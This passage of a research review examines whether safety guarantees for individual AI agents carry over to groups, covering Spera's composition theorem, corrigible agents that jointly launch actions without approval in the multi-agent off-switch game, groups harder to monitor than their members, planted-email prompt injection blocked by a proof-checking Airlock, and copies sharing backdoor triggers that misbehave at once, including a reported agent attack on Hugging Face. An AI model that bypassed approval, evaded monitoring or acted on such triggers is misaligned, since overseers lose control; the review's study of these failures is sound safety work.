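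These skills also belong to a single agent that can use all of them in one session, which is the simplest case for Spera's assumption that a group pools its capabilities. Three separate agents with restricted links between them might pool theirs less completely.

Having a dangerous capability is also different from using it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request and changed only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a flagged pair, so the pair did not make them more willing. In other tests with the same request and skills, some models complied every time and others almost always refused. A model that refuses offers some protection, but replacing it could remove that protection even if the skills stay the same.

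### What the theorem assumes

Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians have long known that combining two sets of facts can lead to conclusions that neither set supports on its own, and security engineers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions. Spera says the contribution is to apply these ideas to AI agents and to provide ways of checking them.

The calculation needs a complete list of rules. If nobody has written down that untrusted text, private data and sending together allow theft, the closure of the trio contains nothing forbidden, and the office wrongly passes with no warning that a rule is missing. The model is therefore more useful for known dangers than for discovering new ones.

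In Spera's model, a system also keeps every capability it gains, but real designs often take capabilities away. Meta gives the example of an agent that first uses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent never has all three permissions at the same time, though in Spera's model it would.

For the same reason, the model leaves out components that block others. Suppose the office adds a checker that stops any outgoing email containing client data. All four agents are safe together if the checker is reliable, but the other three are unsafe without it, so a safe set now has an unsafe subset. Passing a test of the full group no longer shows that smaller groups are safe, and the tester must also find out what happens when the checker breaks.

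In the model, each capability is also either present or absent, so it cannot easily represent the possibility, raised by Hyland and colleagues, that modest amounts of several abilities may together be enough for harm. It also doesn't include the strength of the links between agents, unless a developer lists each link as a separate capability.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that safe parts make a safe whole, but it allows particular guarantees, including contracts between components. As with the bank's agents, a group has no channel to the outside if none of its members has one and no rule can create one, so a developer can check that limit one component at a time. Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure therefore goes further than the proof.

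It also does not imply that most combinations are unsafe. Suppose three of 50 components are dangerous together and there are no other dangers. Only one of the 19,600 groups of three is unsafe. A random group of ten includes all three about 0.6% of the time, and a random group of 25 does about 12% of the time. Random tests of small groups can therefore be almost certain to miss a dangerous combination that is fairly common in large groups.

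### Abilities that nobody listed

In the office example, someone already knew which permissions were dangerous together. Hammond and colleagues are concerned with emergent capabilities that might surprise the people who built the parts. They compare this to a termite colony, which can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to.

Their closest AI example is a standard method in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The method combines a short-sighted actor with a passive critic. For example, an actor at the start of a corridor can leave immediately for 1 point or walk on, earning nothing for the first two steps and 10 points on the third. A short-sighted actor compares the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, and leaves.

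The critic never chooses an action. It only learns to predict the points that will follow from each position *s*, by moving its estimate *V*(*s*) towards

*r* + *γV*(*s′*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next position and *γ* makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, the critic learns a value of 10 for the position just before the final step and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the one before that. Walking on from the start is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. When the actor uses the critic's estimates, it compares 8.1 with 1 and walks on. It has to try walking on occasionally during training, so that the critic has something to learn from.

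The actor still looks only one step ahead and the critic still only predicts, yet together they pursue a reward three steps away. A limit on how far ahead each part looks therefore does not have to limit the whole system. This matters for proposals like Drexler's, which rely partly on services that make no long-term plans. But engineers designed and trained the actor and the critic to work together, so the example does not show that separately built services would combine this way by accident.

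A group could also behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network, each trying to increase users' activity or remove unwanted posts. Together, the bots might steadily shift users' political views. The researchers would call this shift a goal of the group only if doing so helped predict what the bots did next, so the term doesn't imply that the group has a mind.

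They call discussion of such effects in advanced agents "quite speculative", and in 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models. They had firmer evidence of deliberate misuse, including experiments in which people combined two models to do harmful work that neither would do alone.

Spera's model could include a rule with the actor and the critic as preconditions and long-term planning as the result. But someone would have to think of that rule first, which nobody will have done for a truly unexpected ability. Finding such an ability requires either observing the group or having a theory that predicts what the parts will do together. Hammond and colleagues say that existing methods for measuring emergence need a lot of computation and have not yet proved useful in practice.

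### Could general intelligence appear as a patchwork?

Tomašev and colleagues make the largest claim of this kind. They hypothesize that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of less capable agents. The network would pass each job to an agent with the right skill or tool, and split up jobs that no single agent could do. In their financial report example, this gives the network one new ability. Enough such combinations, they suggest, could eventually cover nearly everything people can do.

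Their main argument is economic. The best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialists and for systems that assign work to them. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another make it easier to combine the agents' skills. If connection stays expensive, few agents will connect and general ability will take longer to appear. If it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than safety measures do.

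The change might also be sudden. A new orchestrator that is better at finding and assigning skills could give the network many new abilities at once, even if none of the existing agents changed. Tomašev and colleagues think this could also happen without a central orchestrator, through agents borrowing or buying skills from one another. Such a change would be hard to notice, because nobody would have a single new system to test.

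To support the hypothesis, networks would have to regularly solve problems that no member can solve alone, across many kinds of work. One successful team of financial agents would not be enough. If one strong model did the difficult part of every job, the group would be a general model with helpers, and the patchwork hypothesis would add little to the explanation.

Including people also complicates the test, because a network with human experts could already do almost anything, which would make the claim trivial. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and managed the work, and people did only narrow tasks for them.

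The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be a single model reaching general ability first, and recent progress points more in that direction. Tomašev and colleagues argue that individual models are still far too uneven, and note that most could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. That figure is out of date, as the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparisons with equal budgets also found that groups did worse than single agents on some kinds of work, and in Gu and Lin's tests the cheap helpers still depended on a frontier model. Their savings support the economic argument, but cheap specialists are useful even if general ability stays in a single model. Few of the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted had deliberately connected their agents, so the dense network the hypothesis requires did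 not yet exist.

Other recent papers also predict that advanced intelligence will come from groups. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that intelligence has always depended on interaction between different perspectives, and that its next leap will too. But it also finds small "societies" inside individual reasoning models. If so, a single model may gain some of the advantages of a group without being split into separate units.

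*Position* (2026) argues that orchestrated specialists are a more promising route to AGI than enlarging one model. It draws on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method does best on every possible problem. That is a weak reason to prefer groups, because the theorem also applies to an orchestrator and its specialists, which together form a learning method.

For safety, what a patchwork of systems can do matters more than whether it counts as AGI, which depends partly on the definition. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence is largely a collection of narrow skills, so an "archipelago" of specialist systems should count as general. It contrasts this with the view that real intelligence works by compressing knowledge and drawing analogies, under which a mere collection of specialists would not qualify.

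How AI systems combine would still matter even if a single model reached AGI first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many AGI agents might form automated companies or markets far more capable than any member. These agents would not be narrow, so developers would have to bound the group by limiting the agents' permissions, resources and links to one another.

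## When does a guarantee about each part carry over to the whole?

Spera's theorem shows that safe units can form an unsafe group, but some kinds of limit still hold when developers combine units. Spending limits add up, and some privacy limits weaken at a calculable rate. Many rules of the form "never do this" carry over under stated conditions. But secrecy can fail completely even when every unit obeys its own rule.

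### Limits that add up

If *n* units may each spend *r*, together they can spend *nr*. As with the bank's $10 budgets, the total has no limit unless something also bounds *n*. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of the four agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

Like Ought, Ye and Tan require an agent to take its helpers' budgets out of its own. They tested this rule on 50 research topics with a team of three agents, and the allocations never exceeded the total budget.

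Actual use is harder to cap. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. The software gets a call's token count only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the current one. If each call can use up to *m* tokens and *n* agents are working at once, the group can exceed its budget by almost *nm* tokens. For 100 agents making calls of up to 20,000 tokens, that is almost 2 million tokens. Developers can reduce the overshoot by capping the length of each reply.

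### Limits that weaken at a known rate

Suppose a hospital's records unit tells outside agents how many patients had a certain illness. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much such answers can reveal about any one patient. The unit adds random noise to each count so that, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ by one patient, and any set *S* of possible answers,

P(answer from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(answer from *D′* is in *S*).

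A smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one patient's presence can make an answer at most 10.5% more likely. For a count of patients, adding noise of about 10 in either direction is enough to achieve this.

But an agent that asks the same question 100 times can average the answers. Most of the noise cancels out, and the average is typically within about one patient of the truth. The guarantee for all 100 answers together must therefore be weaker than the guarantee for one. Simple addition gives a total ε of 100 × 0.1 = 10, which allows one patient's presence to make a set of answers 22,000 times more likely. A more careful calculation, known as advanced composition, gives

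ε′ = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1),

where *k* is the number of answers and δ′ is a small allowance for cases in which the bound fails. For *k* = 100 and δ′ = 0.00001, this is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9, and the factor falls from 22,000 to about 350. The result is better because the privacy losses from separate answers partly cancel. For small numbers of answers, simple addition is tighter. With 10 answers it gives 1.0, while the advanced formula gives 1.6.

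Both bounds hold even if the agent chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. They also cover 100 agents that ask one question each and pool the results, but only if the hospital counts all their questions together. If each agent had its own privacy budget, the total allowed privacy loss would grow with the number of agents, just as total allowed spending would if each had its own spending limit.

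Reliability can also weaken at a known rate. Suppose a job succeeds only if all *m* units do their parts, and unit *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use a classical result that the whole job succeeds with probability at least

max(0, *p₁* + … + *pₘ* − (*m* − 1)).

Four units that are each 99% reliable will all succeed on at least 96% of jobs. At 75% each, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because each unit could fail on a different quarter of the jobs. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 32%, but this assumes the units fail independently, which may be false for copies of one model.

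### Limits that carry over under conditions

A guarantee that a unit will behave well often depends on its surroundings. For example, the bank's calculator is guaranteed to produce correct trends only if it receives correct figures. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a unit's contract states an assumption *E* about its surroundings and a guarantee *M* that the unit provides when *E* is true.

The difficulty is that each unit's surroundings include the other units. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, set out the principle that developers would like to use. A group provides *M* under assumption *E* if

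1. the units' guarantees together imply *M*;
2. *E* and the units' guarantees together imply every unit's assumption;
3. every unit fulfils its own contract.

This reasoning can be circular, because one unit's guarantee may depend on a second unit keeping its own, which in turn depends on the first. Abadi and Lamport worked out when such circular reasoning is still valid.

Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) gives a small example. One program controls a number *c* and keeps setting it equal to *d*. Another controls *d* and keeps setting it equal to *c*. Both numbers start at 0. The first program guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is always 0, and the second guarantees that *d* is always 0, assuming that *c* is. Together they keep both numbers at 0.

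Any other two programs with these contracts would do the same. The first program to change its number would break its guarantee while its assumption was still true, which its contract forbids. Both guarantees hold at the start, and if they hold up to step *t*, the contracts require them to hold at step *t* + 1.

If we replace "always 0" with "eventually 1", the same two programs fulfil the new contracts, since each will copy a 1 if the other ever produces one. But neither produces a 1 first, so both numbers stay at 0 for ever and the group doesn't do what both contracts promise. The earlier argument doesn't work here because neither program breaks its promise at any particular moment.

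"Always 0" is a safety property, which in computer science means that a specified bad thing never happens. This is a narrower idea than AI safety. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which means that some good thing eventually happens. Circular assumptions can be sound when they are safety properties, but in general they are not sound when they are liveness properties. The main theorem of the 1993 paper requires the assumptions to be safety properties, although the guarantees may include liveness.

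The exact wording of a contract also matters. Suppose the contract is "if *E*, then *M*", where *E* is the assumption about a unit's surroundings and *M* is the unit's guarantee. The unit could then break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract, as long as its surroundings misbehaved afterward. Abadi and Lamport later required *M* to stay true at least one step longer than *E*.

The bank could apply this reasoning to client names. The reader and the calculator can each be guaranteed never to pass on a name as long as the other never sends it one. Then, if no name enters from outside, neither will ever pass one on. But if each is guaranteed to deliver its part only once the other has delivered, both may wait forever.

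A group that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a useful group needs some liveness guarantees too. A contract guarantees nothing when its assumptions are false. For example, a reader whose contract assumes that no document contains planted instructions has no guarantee once such a document arrives. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that several rules of this kind cannot prove every true property, so failing to find a proof does not show that a group is unsafe.

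### Limits that can fail outright

Noninterference is a secrecy property requiring that what outsiders see does not depend on confidential information. In the late 1980s, the computer security researcher Daryl McCullough found that two systems can each have a form of this property while the system made by connecting them lacks it.

In a version of the classic example, agent A receives confidential messages from clients and also exchanges confidential messages with agent B. At the end of the day, each agent publicly announces whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even. Each agent sends a random number of messages, so either announcement is possible no matter how many it received, and neither announcement reveals anything by itself.

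Suppose B exchanges messages only with A. If clients send *x* messages and the two agents exchange *m*, A announces whether *x* + *m* is odd or even, and B does the same for *m*. The two announcements differ exactly when *x* is odd. With 3 client messages and 7 between the agents, A announces "even" and B announces "odd", so anyone who compares them learns that the number of client messages was odd. The leak is small, but it happens even though both agents followed a rule that kept the secret when they worked separately. McCullough's solution was a stricter property, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that have it are connected.

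Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) helps explain why secrecy is harder than a rule like "never send email". An observer can check the email rule by looking at one run at a time. To check noninterference, the observer must compare runs to find out whether the public would have seen the same thing if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

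When developers connect units, every run of the group still contains a possible run of each unit. If a unit never sends email in any of its possible runs, it won't send any in the group. But connecting units rules out some combinations of runs, and keeping a secret may depend on those combinations being possible. Suppose units A and B each have a message count. Before they are connected, B's count could be odd or even whatever A's count was. Afterwards, the messages they exchange appear in both counts, so A's count may reveal something about B's.

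Making a unit more predictable can cause the same problem. A could already send exactly two messages, but if it always did so, its announcement would reveal whether it had received an odd or an even number of messages.

Some properties that compare runs still hold in a weaker form when parts are combined. Differential privacy, for example, compares the answers from two sets of records. Its guarantee weakens by a predictable amount because the unit adds fresh noise to each answer.

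### Are corrigible agents corrigible together?

The limits that developers might put on the bank's agents fall into several of these groups.

| Limit on each agent | What happens in a group |
|---|---|
| Makes at most 20 searches a day | The limits add up |
| Never sends email outside the bank | Carries over if software blocks such email and no agent can create a new channel |
| Finishes its part once the others have finished theirs | Can fail because the agents wait for one another |
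| Reveals nothing about clients in its public output | Can fail when someone compares several outputs |
| Prefers to wait for a person's approval | Can fail when one agent's action changes the value of another's |

The last of these is a simple form of corrigibility. Christiano, who used the word more broadly, argued that a group of corrigible members need not be corrigible. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove a similar result for the narrower sense in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*.

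They begin with an earlier model of a single agent, which can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Acting is worth *u* to both the agent and the person in charge, and switching off is worth 0. The agent does not know *u*, but its estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows *u* and approves the action with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as both other choices, which is true exactly when

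|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent therefore waits if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the person enough. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either campaign. If both run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4*u₁* + 0.6*u₂*. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off, since 0.48 is less than 0.5. The table lists what agent 1 and then agent 2 expect when neither switches off.

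| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by acting, whether agent 2 acts or waits. Given that agent 1 will act, agent 2 does better by acting too. Both therefore launch their campaigns without approval, although each would expect a better result if both waited. Waiting is unattractive because the manager could then run only the other agent's campaign, which each agent expects to lose money.

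The single-agent formula also explains the change. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's campaign changes the result by

*z* = (0.4*u₁* + 0.6*u₂*) − *u₂* = 0.4(*u₁* − *u₂*).

Agent 1 expects *z* to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. At that variance, it would wait only if the expected value were 0.16 or less, so it does not wait. The expected benefit of acting has fallen slightly, but the uncertainty that made the agent willing to wait has fallen much more.

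If the values of the two campaigns simply add, *z* equals *u₁* and the other agent makes no difference. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case corrigible agents remain corrigible in groups of any size. They call this case "knife-edge" because small changes can break it. For example, if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55, which is over the limit. An agent that expects 0.20 would still wait, so a small bonus matters mainly for agents already close to the limit.

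The model assumes that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's beliefs. It also depends on the manager making mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager always chose the best available option. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence systems that each get a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, so what happens depends on what each system expects the other to do.

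These are mathematical results about agents that can choose whether to wait, not tests of language models. If separate software blocks any campaign launch that hasn't been approved, the agents no longer have that choice. "Never launch without approval" is then a safety property, and it carries over to the group as long as no agent can get around the software.

Nested groups raise the question of whether corrigible agents create corrigible helpers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes changing an agent's goal so that the agent has no reason to create helpers that resist correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation by an agent that can create others. It also proves that no general method can decide whether an agent will ever stop being corrigible after an attacker has modified it arbitrarily.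 Neither paper settles what happens when separately built agents have competing expectations, as in the advertising example.

Corrigibility is probably not the only such property. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, says that a group may be impossible to monitor properly even if each member can be monitored properly, because a harmful job may look innocent in every agent's separate record.

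### Contracts for language-model agents

Several recent projects try to give language-model agents contracts of this kind. Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for joining two agents. If the bank's reader passes figures to its calculator, the conditions are that

- the reader's output has a format that the calculator accepts;
- the output, together with the rules for the handoff, satisfies everything the calculator assumes;
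- nothing the reader may do is forbidden to the calculator;
- the calculator's assumptions still hold after the reader recovers from a mistake.

Multiplying the two agents' success rates also requires assuming that whether the calculator keeps its contract does not depend on what happened inside the reader. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption and rejected it. They propose measuring how often the stages succeed together, then calculating the lowest overall success rate that fits the measurements. In one four-stage dataset, measuring groups of three as well as pairs raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%.

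Such a certificate applies only to the tasks, model versions and arrangement that the developer tested. Replacing a unit would mean testing the group again, even though being able to replace units separately is a supposed advantage of making them small.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, avoid the independence assumption in a different way. They consider a single agent, such as a robot in a care home. One layer checks its plan, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and a third checks its movements. If *U*, *O* and *F* mean that these checks succeed, then

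P(all succeed) = P(*U*) × P(*O* given *U*) × P(*F* given *U* and *O*).

This is always true, but developers have to measure the later probabilities in cases where the earlier checks succeeded. Bensalem and colleagues call the extension to several agents the most important unfinished work.

A stronger guarantee is possible if software checks every action before it happens. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so the Airlock can be much simpler than the agent.

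In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the right consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating, the Airlock blocks the booking. The Airlock also blocks the agent when a planted email leads it to try to send the passport to a stranger. No valid proof exists for either action, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the bad motive or the planted instruction. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent is hostile.

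Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that developers can verify tools separately, such as a payment tool and a booking tool, then use them together without a new proof for every combination. This holds as long as running one tool causes no change that the other's proof ruled out. The result is about one agent that uses several tools under one contract, so it does not cover several agents with separate contracts.

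For chains of components, *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives five conditions under which security controls can be combined. One is that authority never grows along the chain unless someone separately grants it. But the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no method for verifying multi-agent systems part by part that works for every arrangement of agents.

### Learned units have no complete specification

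Abadi and Lamport's theory requires an accurate description of what each unit can do. An engineer can write one for a small circuit and prove that the circuit matches it. Nobody can do this for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training. A proof about a language-model agent therefore has to rely on the software around the agent, and it covers only what that software can observe and control.

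*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid authorisations. Software can compare each refund with the limit, but it can't as easily check whether the agent gave the customer honest advice.

The hotel rule in the travel contract has a similar gap. An AI model rates the hotels, and the family and the agency agree in advance to treat its rating as correct. The Airlock can prove that the recorded rating is at least 7, but not that the family will like the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot fix a contract that specifies the wrong thing.

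A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. *ToolContractGate* (2026) checks each request against the tool's approved description, but treats such changes as a separate problem. In assume-guarantee terms, the change makes the assumption false, and the check cannot detect it.

Secrecy is particularly hard to enforce by checking one action at a time. For example, an agent could pass on private information through its choice among several suitable hotels, even though each booking is acceptable. To find the leak, someone would have to compare runs with different private information and see whether the agent's choice changes.

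Withholding the information from the agent, as Drexler proposed, is easier. The Airlock holds the family's passport and never shows its contents to the agent. This protection depends on the storage software, not on what the model has learned. But an agent needs some private information to do useful work, and the family still has to trust the agent with that information.

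## Do copies of the same unit fail together?

Having several units vote on an answer works well only if they tend to make different mistakes. Copies of one model have identical training, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once for the same reason. Even a few such failures can cancel most of the benefit of adding more copies.

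### How a small shared cause defeats a vote

Suppose five units vote yes or no on a question, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong together is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose that a tenth of each unit's errors come from a single cause that affects all five, such as a misleading phrase in the question. Each unit is still wrong 1% of the time, but all five are wrong together in 0.1% of cases, so the majority is wrong at least 1 time in 1,000, roughly 100 times as often as before. Adding more units wouldn't help. Eleven independent units would give a wrong majority about once in 2 billion cases, but eleven units that share this cause would still do so about 1 time in 1,000.

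A common summary of this problem is the effective number of independent units,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two units' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the units are always wrong together. The formula comes from averaging. The average of *n* independent estimates has 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate, and correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so if the correlation is 0.4, even a million units are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

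In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree.

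The effective number can also make a group look safer than it is. In the example with five voters, the correlation is only about 0.1, which gives 3.6 effective units. Yet the five voters give a wrong majority once in 1,000 cases, while three independent voters would do so only about once in 3,400. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that for three or more models, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together, so developers have to measure that rate directly.

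### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and the versions vote on the output, which engineers hoped would make software more reliable. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment.

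The programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of inputs on which two or more programs would fail if their failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking only for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher or classroom could not explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts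 of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to how the student programmers had worked. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a stricter process, with rules that isolate the teams and requirements that make their programs differ. The critics argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before testing. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

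In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this other experiment had never tested whether programs failed independently. Counting identical faults was not enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group had since tested programs developed by a method close to the critics' own, and had also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

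Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs that decided by majority failed 0.004% of the time on average, about 17 times less often than a single program. The programs' individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often if failures had been independent, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the benefit of voting.

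*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures by only about two-thirds, from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson thought the specification had not caused the common faults they found.

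### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The model's errors in MAKER's million-move run were not independent, although an earlier test had suggested they were. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. With independent errors, the first two votes in the full run would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher before the system discarded suspicious answers. The test sample was too small to reveal the few steps that were unusually hard for the model.

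Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

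Voting among many models can do worse than using the best one. In a test of 15 models described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

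Chen found that all 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading could explain some of these cases. On a set of 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right, but without the options, every model was wrong on 10 of them. Agents usually have to produce their own answers, so multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often they all fail together.

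Chen also compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives comparable figures for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and a typical range for human forecasters. For each correlation, the table uses the formula above to show how many independent units would be equivalent to nine units with that correlation.

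| Units | Correlation between errors | Nine units are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three models' forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.0 to 2.6 |

The rows come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Forecasters also tend to be wrong together when an event surprises everyone, which raises the correlation for both people and models. But the gap between one model and several is large in Chen's study, where the models were similarly accurate.

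### Many products, few base models

Agents bought from several suppliers may all be built on one base model, the general model that each supplier adapts for its own products, and the buyer may be unable to tell. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

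They also simulated a job market to see how shared models would affect applicants. Up to 20 firms used language models to rank applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and got the same ranking, 75% would get none, because the same quarter would get every interview. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since any competent recruiter would reject people who don't suit the job. But if every firm uses the same model, an applicant it wrongly ranks low won't get an interview anywhere.

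### From shared errors to shared misbehaviour

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that copies may also misbehave together. The misbehaviour that concerns Anderson appears only in certain surroundings and needs no lasting goal, whereas many accounts of AI risk involve a model that pursues a hidden goal in every situation. If thousands of copies work in the same code repository or read the same popular website, and something there triggers bad behaviour, every copy that encounters it might start misbehaving at about the same time. The trigger could be a phrase that an attacker has secretly trained the model to respond to, or an idea that happens to affect the model strongly.

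The timing of misbehaviour matters even if the average amount stays the same. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each of which misbehaves on one day in 1,000, and its security team can deal with ten cases a day. If the copies are independent, the team faces about one case a day, and more than ten on roughly 1 day in 100 million. If they all respond to one trigger, nothing happens on most days, but on 1 day in 1,000 the team faces 1,000 cases.

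Tests showing that a model has no consistent hidden goal would not rule out its copies misbehaving together. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy among agents, but thinks AI companies underestimate them. The argument draws on a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The incident is limited evidence for shared triggers, because the agents also communicated, and bad behaviour can spread that way without a shared trigger. Anderson also acknowledges that how strongly the failures correlate would depend on why the agents misbehave, which nobody yet knows.

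Sharing a model has advantages too. A developer who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them and can fix them with one update. Testing is also more efficient. If some input causes a failure 1 time in 1,000, then 3,000 random tests of a single model have a 95% chance of finding it. If those tests are split evenly among five different models, each gets 600, and the chance of finding an equally common flaw in any one model falls to 45%. However, tests can miss a trigger that appears only in real use, and a bad update reaches every copy as quickly as a good one.

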